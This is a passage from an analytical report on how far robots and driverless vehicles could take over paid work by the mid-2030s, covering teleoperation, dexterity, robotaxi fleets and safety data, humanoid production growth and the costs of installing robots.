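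In one comparison, the T-shirt test, π0.7 and human operators controlled the same industrial robot, which was new to both, and π0.7 matched the operators' performance. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, so on that task, at least, human intelligence gave the robot no advantage.

Companies now use teleoperation largely to collect training data. ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* names lack of data as the main reason for using it commercially, except in work such as remote surgery, nuclear decommissioning and hazardous inspection. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes start-ups in China, India, Europe and the United States that sell recordings of people controlling robots.

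Remote operators also cover for robots that can't yet manage alone. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* says that remote operators controlled NEO, 1X's home humanoid, in large parts of its launch videos, and that in a reviewer's video NEO spent five minutes trying to load three items into a dishwasher. Brooks pointed out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026 that every food delivery by robot still involves at least three people: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by in case of problems.

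Dorr sees teleoperation as a way for robots to start work before they can handle everything. Human operators would step in only when a robot got stuck, so one person could support several machines, as already happens with driverless taxis. Dorr suggests that by the early 2030s a plumber or doctor might work through a robot the customer already owns. Steve Crowe, an editor at The Robot Report, similarly urged 1X to start by selling the services of a remote worker operating a robot. One reader objected that remote cleaning would take as long as ordinary cleaning.

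Remote operation works as a bridge only if the robots can already do most of the job. In the country with 30 million workers, robots would have to do the work of 6 million people to cross the society threshold. If robots working at human speed took on that much work but needed an operator a tenth of the time, they would need at least 600,000 operators, and the machines themselves would do 18% of the country's paid work. If they needed help half the time, there would be 3 million operators, and the machines would do only 10%. With full-time remote control, machines would take over none of the work, though much of it might move to people in other countries.

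ABI Research thinks the gaps in humanoids' abilities may never fully close, which would make teleoperation permanent. The Robot Report argues that if robots always need fresh human demonstrations, the people giving them might as well do the work themselves. That argument is right if every new kitchen needs its own demonstrations, but a recording that improves thousands of robots could be worth making even if robots always needed more recordings.

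### Moravec's paradox

The computers that beat the world champions at chess and Go needed people to move the pieces. This illustrates Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Fortune (2026) compares a robot doing a backflip with one opening a door. The backflip looks harder, but the robot mainly has to control its own body in free space, a physics problem that computers have handled well for decades. To open a door, it has to find and turn a handle it may never have seen, then get through before the door swings shut.

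The company Physical Intelligence gives the usual evolutionary explanation of the paradox. Our ancestors had to handle objects every day but hardly ever had to do calculus, so we are very good at manual work and barely notice how difficult it is. Few people write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, and fewer could do it well, so a language model can't learn the skill from text. The company concludes that the paradox is largely about missing data and should weaken as robots collect more.

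Levine thinks the paradox also explains why robots can do some fairly long tasks with almost no memory. The laundry robot Patel saw remembered only about the last second, yet it could turn a pair of shorts the right way out and fold them. Levine compares this to an Olympic swimmer who has practised so much that they don't need to think about each stroke.

If manual skill and reasoning are as separate as the paradox suggests, robots could become skilled with their hands long before anyone builds AGI. An AI could also do every desk job and still be clumsy. The paradox supports RethinkX's case and weakens Binder's, though Binder could reply that an AI able to learn any desk job could also learn to use its hands.

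### Two roboticists on dexterity

Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He thinks it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. His main reason has to do with the sense of touch.

Brooks argues that machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to capture the right information. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and video of a hand at work captures none of what they detect.

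Brooks supports this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. This shows how much touch helps, but she still lit the match, so a robot without touch might manage such tasks slowly. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had learned to handle matches with all her senses working, while a robot trained only on video has neither advantage.

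Physical Intelligence tested a similar claim more directly, using Holson's proposed "Robot Olympics" of 15 everyday tasks, which Brooks had cited as things that any eight-year-old can do and humanoids can't. Three months after Brooks's essay, the company reported that its robots had completed the hardest task in three of the five categories (going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan) and the second-hardest task in the other two. The hardest tasks in those two were physically impossible for the robots' grippers, which were too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

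Robots therefore need less touch for these tasks than Brooks's argument suggests. But the success rate was only 52%, so they may still need touch to do the tasks reliably. Later results are consistent with this. For example, Google DeepMind's humanoid could usually unscrew a light bulb but rarely screw one in.

Brooks and Levine also disagree about how long this will take. In September 2025 Levine gave five years as his median estimate for a robot that can run a home by itself. He reasons that robots can learn on the job because most household mistakes are easy to correct, and that language models supply common sense about unfamiliar situations, so a robot can now work out what might happen if it walks past a slippery-floor sign. When Patel suggested that such a robot could do most blue-collar work, Levine wouldn't estimate how much of that work it could do and said he expected robots to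 work alongside people at first. In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, he said that useful robots might reach more predictable workplaces that year or the next, and homes a few years after that.

Brooks doesn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, but hopes they will be by 2040. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Levine thinks robotics needs a better combination of known ideas rather than a profoundly new one. If robots do need a new way to capture and learn from touch, then on Brooks's timescale they would still be unable to do most delicate handwork in 2036. Both men have a commercial interest in the answer, since Levine's company sells robot models and Brooks's sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete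 with humanoids for investment.

Their forecasts conflict less over routine work in predictable places, where a robot can often manage with a simple gripper. Care is much harder. Brooks says nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot that can help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet, or even do just one of these tasks. Levine's five-year estimate was for housework rather than care. In 2036, robots in care homes might carry trays and make beds while people still do all the lifting and washing of residents.

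## Driverless vehicles as a test case

Of the large occupations, driving is probably the best candidate for machines to take over without general AI. Millions of people do it for pay, the job centres on one skill, and some taxis already run without a driver. Driving also avoids the contact with objects that makes manual work so hard for robots. If narrow robotics can't cross the sector threshold in driving, it is unlikely to do so in cleaning or care.

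### From desert races to paid rides

In the 1980s, researchers had vans that could steer themselves. The modern effort began with races for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2004 the best entrant got about 7 miles along a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six completed a mock city course with traffic.

Google hired several of the contestants and started its own project in 2009, which later became Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, dates Waymo's first driverless service for the public to 2020, in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

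It took eleven years to get from Google's first experiments to cars that the public could ride in without a driver. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss why such progress is slow. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers driverless cars, recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. It was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

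### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities and plans to open in London and Tokyo, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Bloomberg's estimates, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 Waymo cars at the start of September, including more than 2,100 in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas.

The best ride figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. That is roughly 24 rides a day for each car. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy, the whole fleet would provide about 600,000 rides a week.

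Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, is Waymo's main rival outside the United States. Baidu counted 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 250,000 a week. Baidu (2026) gave no ride total for the third quarter but reported that the service covered 30 cities and drove 34 million kilometres, about 21 million miles. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone in the same quarter.

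Tesla started later than Waymo and is growing faster. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless vehicles in mid-November, against 1,321 for Waymo. Teslarati had counted 42 Teslas in late May. But registered cars don't necessarily carry riders. Waymo's Texas total is more than double the roughly 500 cars Bloomberg estimated it had in service there in September. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) lists eight cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla's service runs around the clock, plus San Francisco, where a person still supervises each car.

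These fleets are tiny compared with the number of people who drive for a living. The United States has roughly 2 million drivers of heavy lorries, well over a million delivery drivers, and several hundred thousand taxi and shuttle drivers, plus many people who drive part-time for Uber and Lyft. If a full-time taxi driver gives about 80 rides a week, Waymo does the work of some 7,500 drivers, or about 0.2% of the country's paid driving.

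### How a car manages without a driver

Before Waymo opens in a city, its staff drive and record the streets to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. In service, the car works out exactly where it is by comparing this map with readings from its cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Learned models identify other road users and predict where they will go. The software then chooses a path and turns it into steering and braking, repeating this cycle many times a second. Tesla relies on cameras and does not use lidar.

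Engineers class these cars as Level 4: they need no human supervision but work only under certain conditions. No car yet reaches Level 5, the ability to drive anywhere in any conditions. In practice, each service operates only within a set area. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo covers more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco but only about 130 in Houston. A taxi company can work within this limit by turning down trips that cross the boundary. That would be much harder for a haulage company that has to deliver wherever its customers are.

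Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, describes driverless cars as more general than factory robots but still quite specialised, since they can only drive. Newer systems fit that description less well. In December 2025 Waymo described a design in which a fast network handles ordinary driving while a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning car in the road. In November 2026 Gasgoo, a Chinese car-industry news service, reported that Baidu had unveiled a "world model", a simulator that learns how scenes unfold, to train its driving software.

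If these general models get driverless cars into most cities, driving will be a weaker example of narrow technology. But the models weren't necessary to start a service, since Waymo was carrying the public without drivers two years before ChatGPT came out.

### The people who remain

When the software can't find a safe way forward, the car contacts a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry. At Waymo the software keeps control of the car and can reject the advice. But Tesla told the US Senate that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, and Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, says that operators at Baidu and its Chinese rival WeRide can also take over.

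In February, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Half of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Even if all 70 were always busy, a car would have a person's attention on average only 2.3% of the time. Remote help on that scale offsets little of the labour that driverless cars save.

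Until recently, companies kept secret how often their driverless cars need help. Seven companies answered questions about remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but all refused to give a rate. Hubbard's California data now show that Waymo cars stop for remote help about four times per 100 rides. The help is sometimes wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

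Regulators can also choose to require human operators. Human Progress says that China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly because officials worried about the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. China has since loosened the rule. Fleets everywhere also need people to clean, charge and repair the cars, and to fetch them when they get stuck.

### Whether the cars are safer than people

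Waymo publishes a comparison covering 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It counts the crashes Waymo must report to the federal regulator, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records for the same cities, excluding motorways. Waymo's researchers weight it towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raise the injury figure to allow for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people never report. On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

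IIHS independently reached a similar result, which matters because a company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The advantage was 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but there was none in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

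The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that Waymo's cars stayed off motorways during the study and often drive empty, so there are fewer people on board to get hurt. Empty seats probably don't explain much of the drop in injury crashes, though. In Waymo's own data, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and airbags depend mainly on how hard the impact is. Deaths are harder to judge because American drivers have only about one fatal accident per 80 million miles. At that rate, even 271 million miles would produce only three or four, too few for a reliable comparison.

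The evidence for the other companies is much thinner. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes Tesla's first safety report, which covers 3.1 million driverless miles, about 1% of Waymo's total. The report lists no injuries, whereas Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance. But it counts only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out one in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital.

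Baidu's chief executive says that Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times as good as human drivers', according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Baidu reports one airbag deployment per 14.4 million driverless kilometres. This is low by American standards, but the company gives no figure for human drivers on the same Chinese roads.

### What speeds and slows the spread

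Good average safety hasn't protected companies from the consequences of single accidents. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main US rival, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo had a milder setback in 2026, when it halted motorway trips for more than two months. Hubbard thinks the halt may explain why Waymo's rides in California dipped over the summer.

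Regulators approve driverless services place by place. California's regulator did not let Waymo expand into Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026. Apollo Go began tests in London in July with safety operators on board, and hopes to carry riders in 2027 if regulators agree. Dubai, by contrast, aims for a quarter of all trips to be autonomous by 2030, according to Baidu and Uber.

Liability is also shifting from drivers to companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes the company behind a self-driving system responsible for how the car drives. This should speed adoption if the cars cause few claims, as Waymo's have so far. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study covering 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. But an insurer can't be sure that a record from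 Phoenix will hold in a snowy city.

Organised resistance to driverless vehicles has mostly targeted lorries. The Teamsters, the main American drivers' union, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless lorry. The legislature passed both bills, but the governor vetoed them. If he had signed either one, these lorries would have needed a person on board in the most populous US state, however good the technology was.

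The price of the car adds fairly little to the cost of a driverless ride. Tesla sells its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription. Even a $100,000 car that lasted five years at 24 rides a day would cost only a little over $2 a ride. Yet the division of Alphabet that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Waymo doesn't account for all of that loss, but research, depots and expansion are evidently expensive. Cars also earn nothing when empty, and 48% of Waymo's miles in California that quarter had no rider aboard.

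Investors still seem willing to fund driverless vehicles. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Investors may be less patient with less fashionable machines. Six years ago, Lee wrote that Starship's pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, since they worked well and needed no breakthrough. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance and thin margins are part of the reason.

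### Driverless lorries in mines

Mines remove most of these obstacles. The owner controls the roads, keeps pedestrians out and fits every other vehicle with a tracking device, and the trucks repeat the same few routes between the digger and the crusher. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, put driverless trucks into commercial use at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, twelve years before Waymo's public service in Phoenix. Komatsu's trucks followed preset routes using satellite positioning and had nothing resembling a foundation model.

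The economic case is also strong. The mining company Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks worked 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, and that hauling cost about 15% less. Its controllers in Perth supervise trucks about 1,500 kilometres away. Drivers at remote Australian mines are expensive because the company has to fly them in and house them.

After 18 years, only thousands of large mine trucks are driverless, a minority of the world's total. Some mines have switched over completely. Others have trucks with years of use left, lower-paid drivers, or too little traffic to justify the control system. Technology that works and saves money can therefore take well over ten years to spread through an industry, even where it needs no public roads and involves few voters.

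### Does driving cross the sector threshold?

Driverless vehicles fell far short of transforming society within a decade, counting from the DARPA race of 2004. By 2014 no driverless car had carried a paying member of the public, and 22 years after the race driverless vehicles do well under 1% of paid driving in the United States.

Counting from the start of Waymo's public service in 2020, the decade ends in 2030. That is too soon for driverless heavy lorries to transform freight, since Aurora, an American company, began driverless freight runs in Texas only in 2025. Driverless taxis have a better chance. Lyft, the smaller of the two big US ride-hailing companies, gave about 16 million rides a week in 2024, so a plausible guess for the whole American market is 60 million a week, which would give Waymo a 1% share. To reach half the market by 2030, driverless services would have to grow fiftyfold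 in four years, or more than two and a half times every year, but Waymo's rides in California grew by half in the past year.

The answer could change if the decade is counted from 2026. Growth of 50% a year would take driverless services from 1% of American rides to half in a little under ten years, and doubling every year would take them there in under six. Tesla's expansion makes the faster rate conceivable. Taxi driving could therefore cross the sector threshold by 2036 without general AI, if it counts as a large occupation. Most professional drivers carry goods, and their jobs would change later.

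### What carries over to other robots

Waymo expanded much faster once its technology worked. The company took two years to add San Francisco after Phoenix, but it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on a single day, 1 September 2026. A robot that can reliably clean hotel rooms in one city might spread in the same way, since hotel rooms probably differ less between cities than traffic does.

Household and hotel robots may also be able to start work at a lower standard of reliability. Waymo had to reach very high reliability before it could remove the driver because a collision can't be undone, whereas most housework mistakes are easy to correct. Housework also doesn't require a city's permission. These advantages disappear in care work, where a robot that is halfway through lifting someone can't safely stop and wait for help, as a car usually can.

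Remote assistance will probably transfer less well to other robots. A remote worker can get a car past a closed lane with brief instructions because the car can steer itself. A robot that has tangled a sheet needs someone to move its hands, which takes longer and requires a better connection. Handling objects also limits driverless delivery, since a van can reach the right street but somebody still has to carry the parcel to the door.

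Cotra and Lee disagree about the most important difference between driverless cars and humanoid robots. Cotra thinks that inadequate software holds humanoids back, as it held back driverless cars, and that production could grow quickly once the software is good enough. Lee replies that the robots' bodies aren't ready. Waymo could put its software into cars that manufacturers had spent a century making cheap, durable and easy to repair. Nobody can yet buy a humanoid like that, and Lee expects the move from a fully capable prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

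## How many robots could be built and installed in ten years

Lee's 10 to 20 years is a guess about how fast factories can build robots and buyers can put them to work. The longest record on both comes from industrial arms. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, puts the world's stock at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China. Since the stock grew by only about 400,000, owners must have retired nearly 200,000.

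If the number of factory robots grows 9% a year, it will rise from 5 million to about 12 million in ten years. The IFR forecasts slightly slower growth, with annual installations rising from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so there would be one robot for every 300 workers. A robot that welds day and night can do the work of several people, but even if each robot did the work of five, 12 million would do less than 2% of the world's paid work. At these growth rates, factory robots could change individual industries, but they wouldn't do a fifth of the work in any large country.

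The number of some other kind of robot would have to grow much faster. Humanoids are the usual candidate, because one design could in principle work in kitchens, hotels and warehouses.

### Counting humanoids

Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from about 7,000 to more than 18,000. The low figure comes from the IFR, as reported in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, and the high one from the market research firm IDC, in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025. Its count had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

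The head of a Chinese industry body gave a much higher figure in August, saying that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the body's report didn't disclose how the body counted them. IDC's figure for China over the same months is just over 19,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

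Estimates differ partly because analysts count different things. The IFR includes robots without legs but excludes consumer and military robots. Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), so its figures omit prototypes, trials and robots that makers keep for themselves. Totals also depend on when a robot is counted. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, but that difference is far too small to explain a twofold gap between estimates. The Chinese total may include many robots that makers built for their own training centres, but outsiders cannot check this. The gap matters less for a ten-year forecast, because an industry that doubles its output every year would make up the difference in one year.

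Few of these robots do productive work. Counterpoint says over 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to factories and 5% to warehouses, so factories and warehouses took about 4,000 robots. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants.

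A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms could both be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, such as dancing in a shopping centre. The newest figures support that broader reading. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to parks, shops and other public places. One Chinese theme park operator expects to have about 1,000 humanoids by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids work for them.

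### Ten years of compound growth

Suppose makers build 100,000 capable robots in the first year, a number humanoid makers could reach in 2027. Shanghai's AgiBot went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in three months, and Unitree has promised investors that it will be able to build 75,000 humanoids a year, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：今年中國人形機器人產量年增94% 宇樹智元拿下八成市場* (2026).

If output then grows by 40% a year, makers will build about 10 million robots over the next ten years. If it doubles every year, they will build about 205 million.

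A robot that runs 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does five hours' worth of human work a day, or about 1,800 hours' worth a year if it runs every day. That is roughly one full-time job, so one robot can be counted as one worker. The United States has about 170 million workers, which puts its society threshold at 34 million robots. The threshold for the whole world is about 720 million.

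| Yearly growth in output | Built in the tenth year | Built in all ten years | Share of US work, if every robot went there | Share of world work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.9 million | 10 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| 55% | 8 million | 22 million | 13% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 102 million | 205 million | over 100% | 6% |

If output doubles every year, makers pass a total of 34 million robots in the eighth year, but after ten years they have built less than a third of what the world threshold requires. Output would have to grow by about 130% a year to reach that threshold within ten years. The table also overstates how many robots would be working, because it assumes that none wears out. If each lasts three years, about 180 million of the 205 million robots built with doubling would still be running after ten years, but only about 6 million of the 10 million built with slower growth.

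The United States employs roughly 3 million cleaners. Even the slowest path in the table would supply 6 million robots, enough to cross the sector threshold for cleaning there, provided the robots could do the work.

### The fastest ramps on record

The 55% in the table is the average annual growth in Tesla's deliveries of electric cars, which rose from about 22,000 in 2013 to 1.8 million in 2023. Deliveries more than doubled only once in that decade, in 2018, although Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that Tesla more than doubled its production in many years. Todd also gives a lower bound of 30% a year, a rate that many large companies have sustained.

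A few manufacturers expanded faster for a while. Ford made around 10,000 Model Ts in 1909 and half a million in 1916, growth of about 75% a year. The Chinese carmaker BYD sold about 190,000 electric and plug-in hybrid cars in 2020 and 4.3 million in 2024, so sales more than doubled each year on average. But BYD had been making cars since 2003 and could shift its plants and dealers away from petrol models. Robot makers have no similar plants and dealers to convert unless they take over another company's.

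If car factories converted half of their capacity by weight to humanoid robots, they would produce nearly a billion a year, and Todd thinks the conversion might take under five years. This figure assumes that the world makes about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total, and that a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If nobody converts car factories, Todd estimates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, with production doubling every year.

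Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make, though. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum discussion of these estimates, readers object that a humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and that people would still want cars. Todd accepts that the extra processing might halve the estimate. That would still leave hundreds of millions of robots a year, so the estimate depends mostly on how quickly factories could switch to making robots.

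The best precedent for a rapid increase in robot production is American aircraft manufacturing in the Second World War. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. Output rose eightfold in the first two years but only doubled in the next two, although the government had stopped civilian car production. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run needed about three years from the start of construction to reach its target of one aircraft an hour. A country that gave robots the same priority could probably double production every year for several years, but nobody has shown that it could do so for ten.

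Market forecasters expect very fast growth at first. IDC now expects more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, about 50% more than it forecast in the spring, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*. Bank of America expects 1.2 million. To get from Counterpoint's figure of roughly 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's, makers would have to double output every year. If they managed that and then grew at the pace of electric cars, they would build about 27 million more robots between 2031 and 2036, still fewer than the United States alone would need. Omdia, a research firm, is more cautious. It forecasts 2.6 million a year by 2035 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), which is close to output in the last year of the 40% path.

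### What an hour of robot work costs

Makers will expand this fast only if buyers can make money from the robots. In *This time, we are the horses*, Seba, Dorr and Libby of RethinkX give the example of a robot that costs $200,000 over its life and works 20,000 hours, which comes to $10 an hour. They expect the hourly cost to fall below $1 before 2035 and say the world should be able to build humanoids at least as fast as it builds cars. However, they expect the disruption to take 15 to 20 years rather than ten.

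A robot that costs $10 an hour but works at a quarter of human speed needs four hours for a job that takes a person one hour, so the job costs $40. In much of the world, it would be cheaper to pay a person.

Binder says a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. That is correct if the robot works around the clock, as fast as a person, and does $30 worth of work an hour, since it would then take 1,000 hours, or 42 days. If the same robot worked 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would do $150 worth of work a day and take 200 days to earn back its price, not counting supervision, repairs or installation. Most businesses would still consider a 200-day payback excellent.

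The result depends heavily on the wage. Where a worker costs $8 an hour, the same robot needs 750 days. Most of the world's workers earn less than that, which is another reason the threshold is much harder to reach for the whole world than for a rich country.

It also depends on finding 20 hours of work a day for each robot. *Humanoid Robots*, an essay on the website of Brooks's company Robust.ai, puts the yearly cost of running a humanoid at $26,000, including $2,000 for supervision. Paying a person $30 an hour for one eight-hour shift, six days a week, costs about $75,000 a year, so a robot as fast as a person would save its owner $49,000. A robot working the same shift at a quarter of human speed would do $19,000 worth of work and lose its owner $7,000. Warehouses can run all night, but hotels have to clean most of their rooms between one guest's departure and the next guest's arrival.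 They would need four slow robots to replace one cleaner, and those robots would stand idle until the next morning.

Humanoids sold for an average of about $30,000 in the first half of 2026, based on IDC's figures of just over $740 million spent on nearly 25,000 robots. Small models bought for research and shows lower that average. UBTECH, a Chinese company that supplies car and electronics factories, took in about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, or roughly $110,000 each, including services. At that price, the quarter-speed robot would need two years just to earn back its purchase price.

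Prices should fall as output grows. Todd assumes a drop of 20% each time production doubles, about the rate for solar panels. Five doublings from today's 50,000 a year would raise output to 1.6 million and cut the price of a $30,000 robot to about $10,000. Repairs may not get cheaper as quickly. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for them, but one reader points out that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and might need two new engines and three transmissions in that time. Todd conceded that the hardware cost could be twice the original estimate.

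### Getting a robot to work on site

An industrial robot costs much less than its full installation. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. With about 542,000 robots installed in 2024, that comes to about $31,000 each. A common industry rule of thumb is that a finished installation costs around three times as much as the robot, which would make it about $90,000.

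The rest of the money goes to engineering. Specialists called integrators design a gripper and fixtures for the task, connect the arm to the other machines, and program and test it, often while the owner loses production. If the product changes, they may have to do much of this again.

Somebody also has to show that the whole installation is safe, since a harmless arm becomes dangerous when it holds a blade. The usual solution is a fence and a switch that cuts the power when a person opens the gate. A fence doesn't suit a humanoid that walks among people, and cutting the power may make a two-legged robot fall over. Safety is even harder to show when behaviour is learned, because a robot with a foundation model may do something the inspector never saw, instead of repeating the same movements as a programmed arm does. The IFR's press release on its *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that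 AI makes testing and validation more complex, and calls for certification to international standards and clear rules on liability.

Installation cost affects payback time more than anything except speed. If integration adds $60,000 to the price of the $30,000 robot, and repairs and supervision reduce its earnings by $12,000 a year, it needs about 770 days to break even. At 20 hours a day, it would reach the 20,000-hour lifetime RethinkX assumes after 1,000 days. The owner would make a profit for less than eight months, and one expensive repair could eliminate that profit. If setup cost $5,000 instead, the robot would break even in about 300 days. Many buyers would accept those terms, but most would refuse to pay $60,000 for integration.

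A robot that needs little setup would also spread faster because the world has a limited number of integrators. If each installation took two weeks of an engineer's time, installing the 102 million robots in the last year of the doubling path would keep about 4.5 million engineers busy full-time. If installation took one day, 450,000 would be enough. Hardly any would be needed if owners could show robots the job themselves, as Generalist AI hopes. Better transfer would make the most difference to the numbers by reducing installation time. A general robot could also move to another job when the first one ended, so buying one would be less risky.

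Leasing already removes some of that risk. IDC says users' acceptance of leases and subscriptions has doubled in a year. Counterpoint Research, in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, expects dedicated platforms to manage and maintain rented robots. A small factory that would never spend $90,000 on an experiment might rent a robot for a month. But the leasing company then pays for setup and breakdowns, and it will stop offering leases if customers keep returning the robots.

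### Joints, magnets and batteries

Actuators, which combine a motor, gears and bearings to move each joint, account for more than half of the materials in a humanoid, according to a Bank of America analysis in Investor.bg's *Митата на Тръмп попарват амбициите на САЩ сферата на хуманоидните роботи*. Chinese factories make many of the special motors and precision bearings in actuators. Building 102 million robots a year, with 30 powered joints each, would take about 3 billion actuators a year. Car factories don't make anything very similar in such numbers, so making actuators looks like a bigger obstacle to converting those factories than final assembly.

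The motors need strong magnets, which contain the rare-earth metal neodymium. If each robot used 3 kilograms of magnets, a plausible figure for a full-size humanoid, the robots built in the last year of the doubling path would need about 300,000 tonnes, roughly equal to current annual world production. On the 55% path, they would need less than a tenth of that. China produces around 90% of these magnets. When it began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, Elon Musk said the rule was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid.

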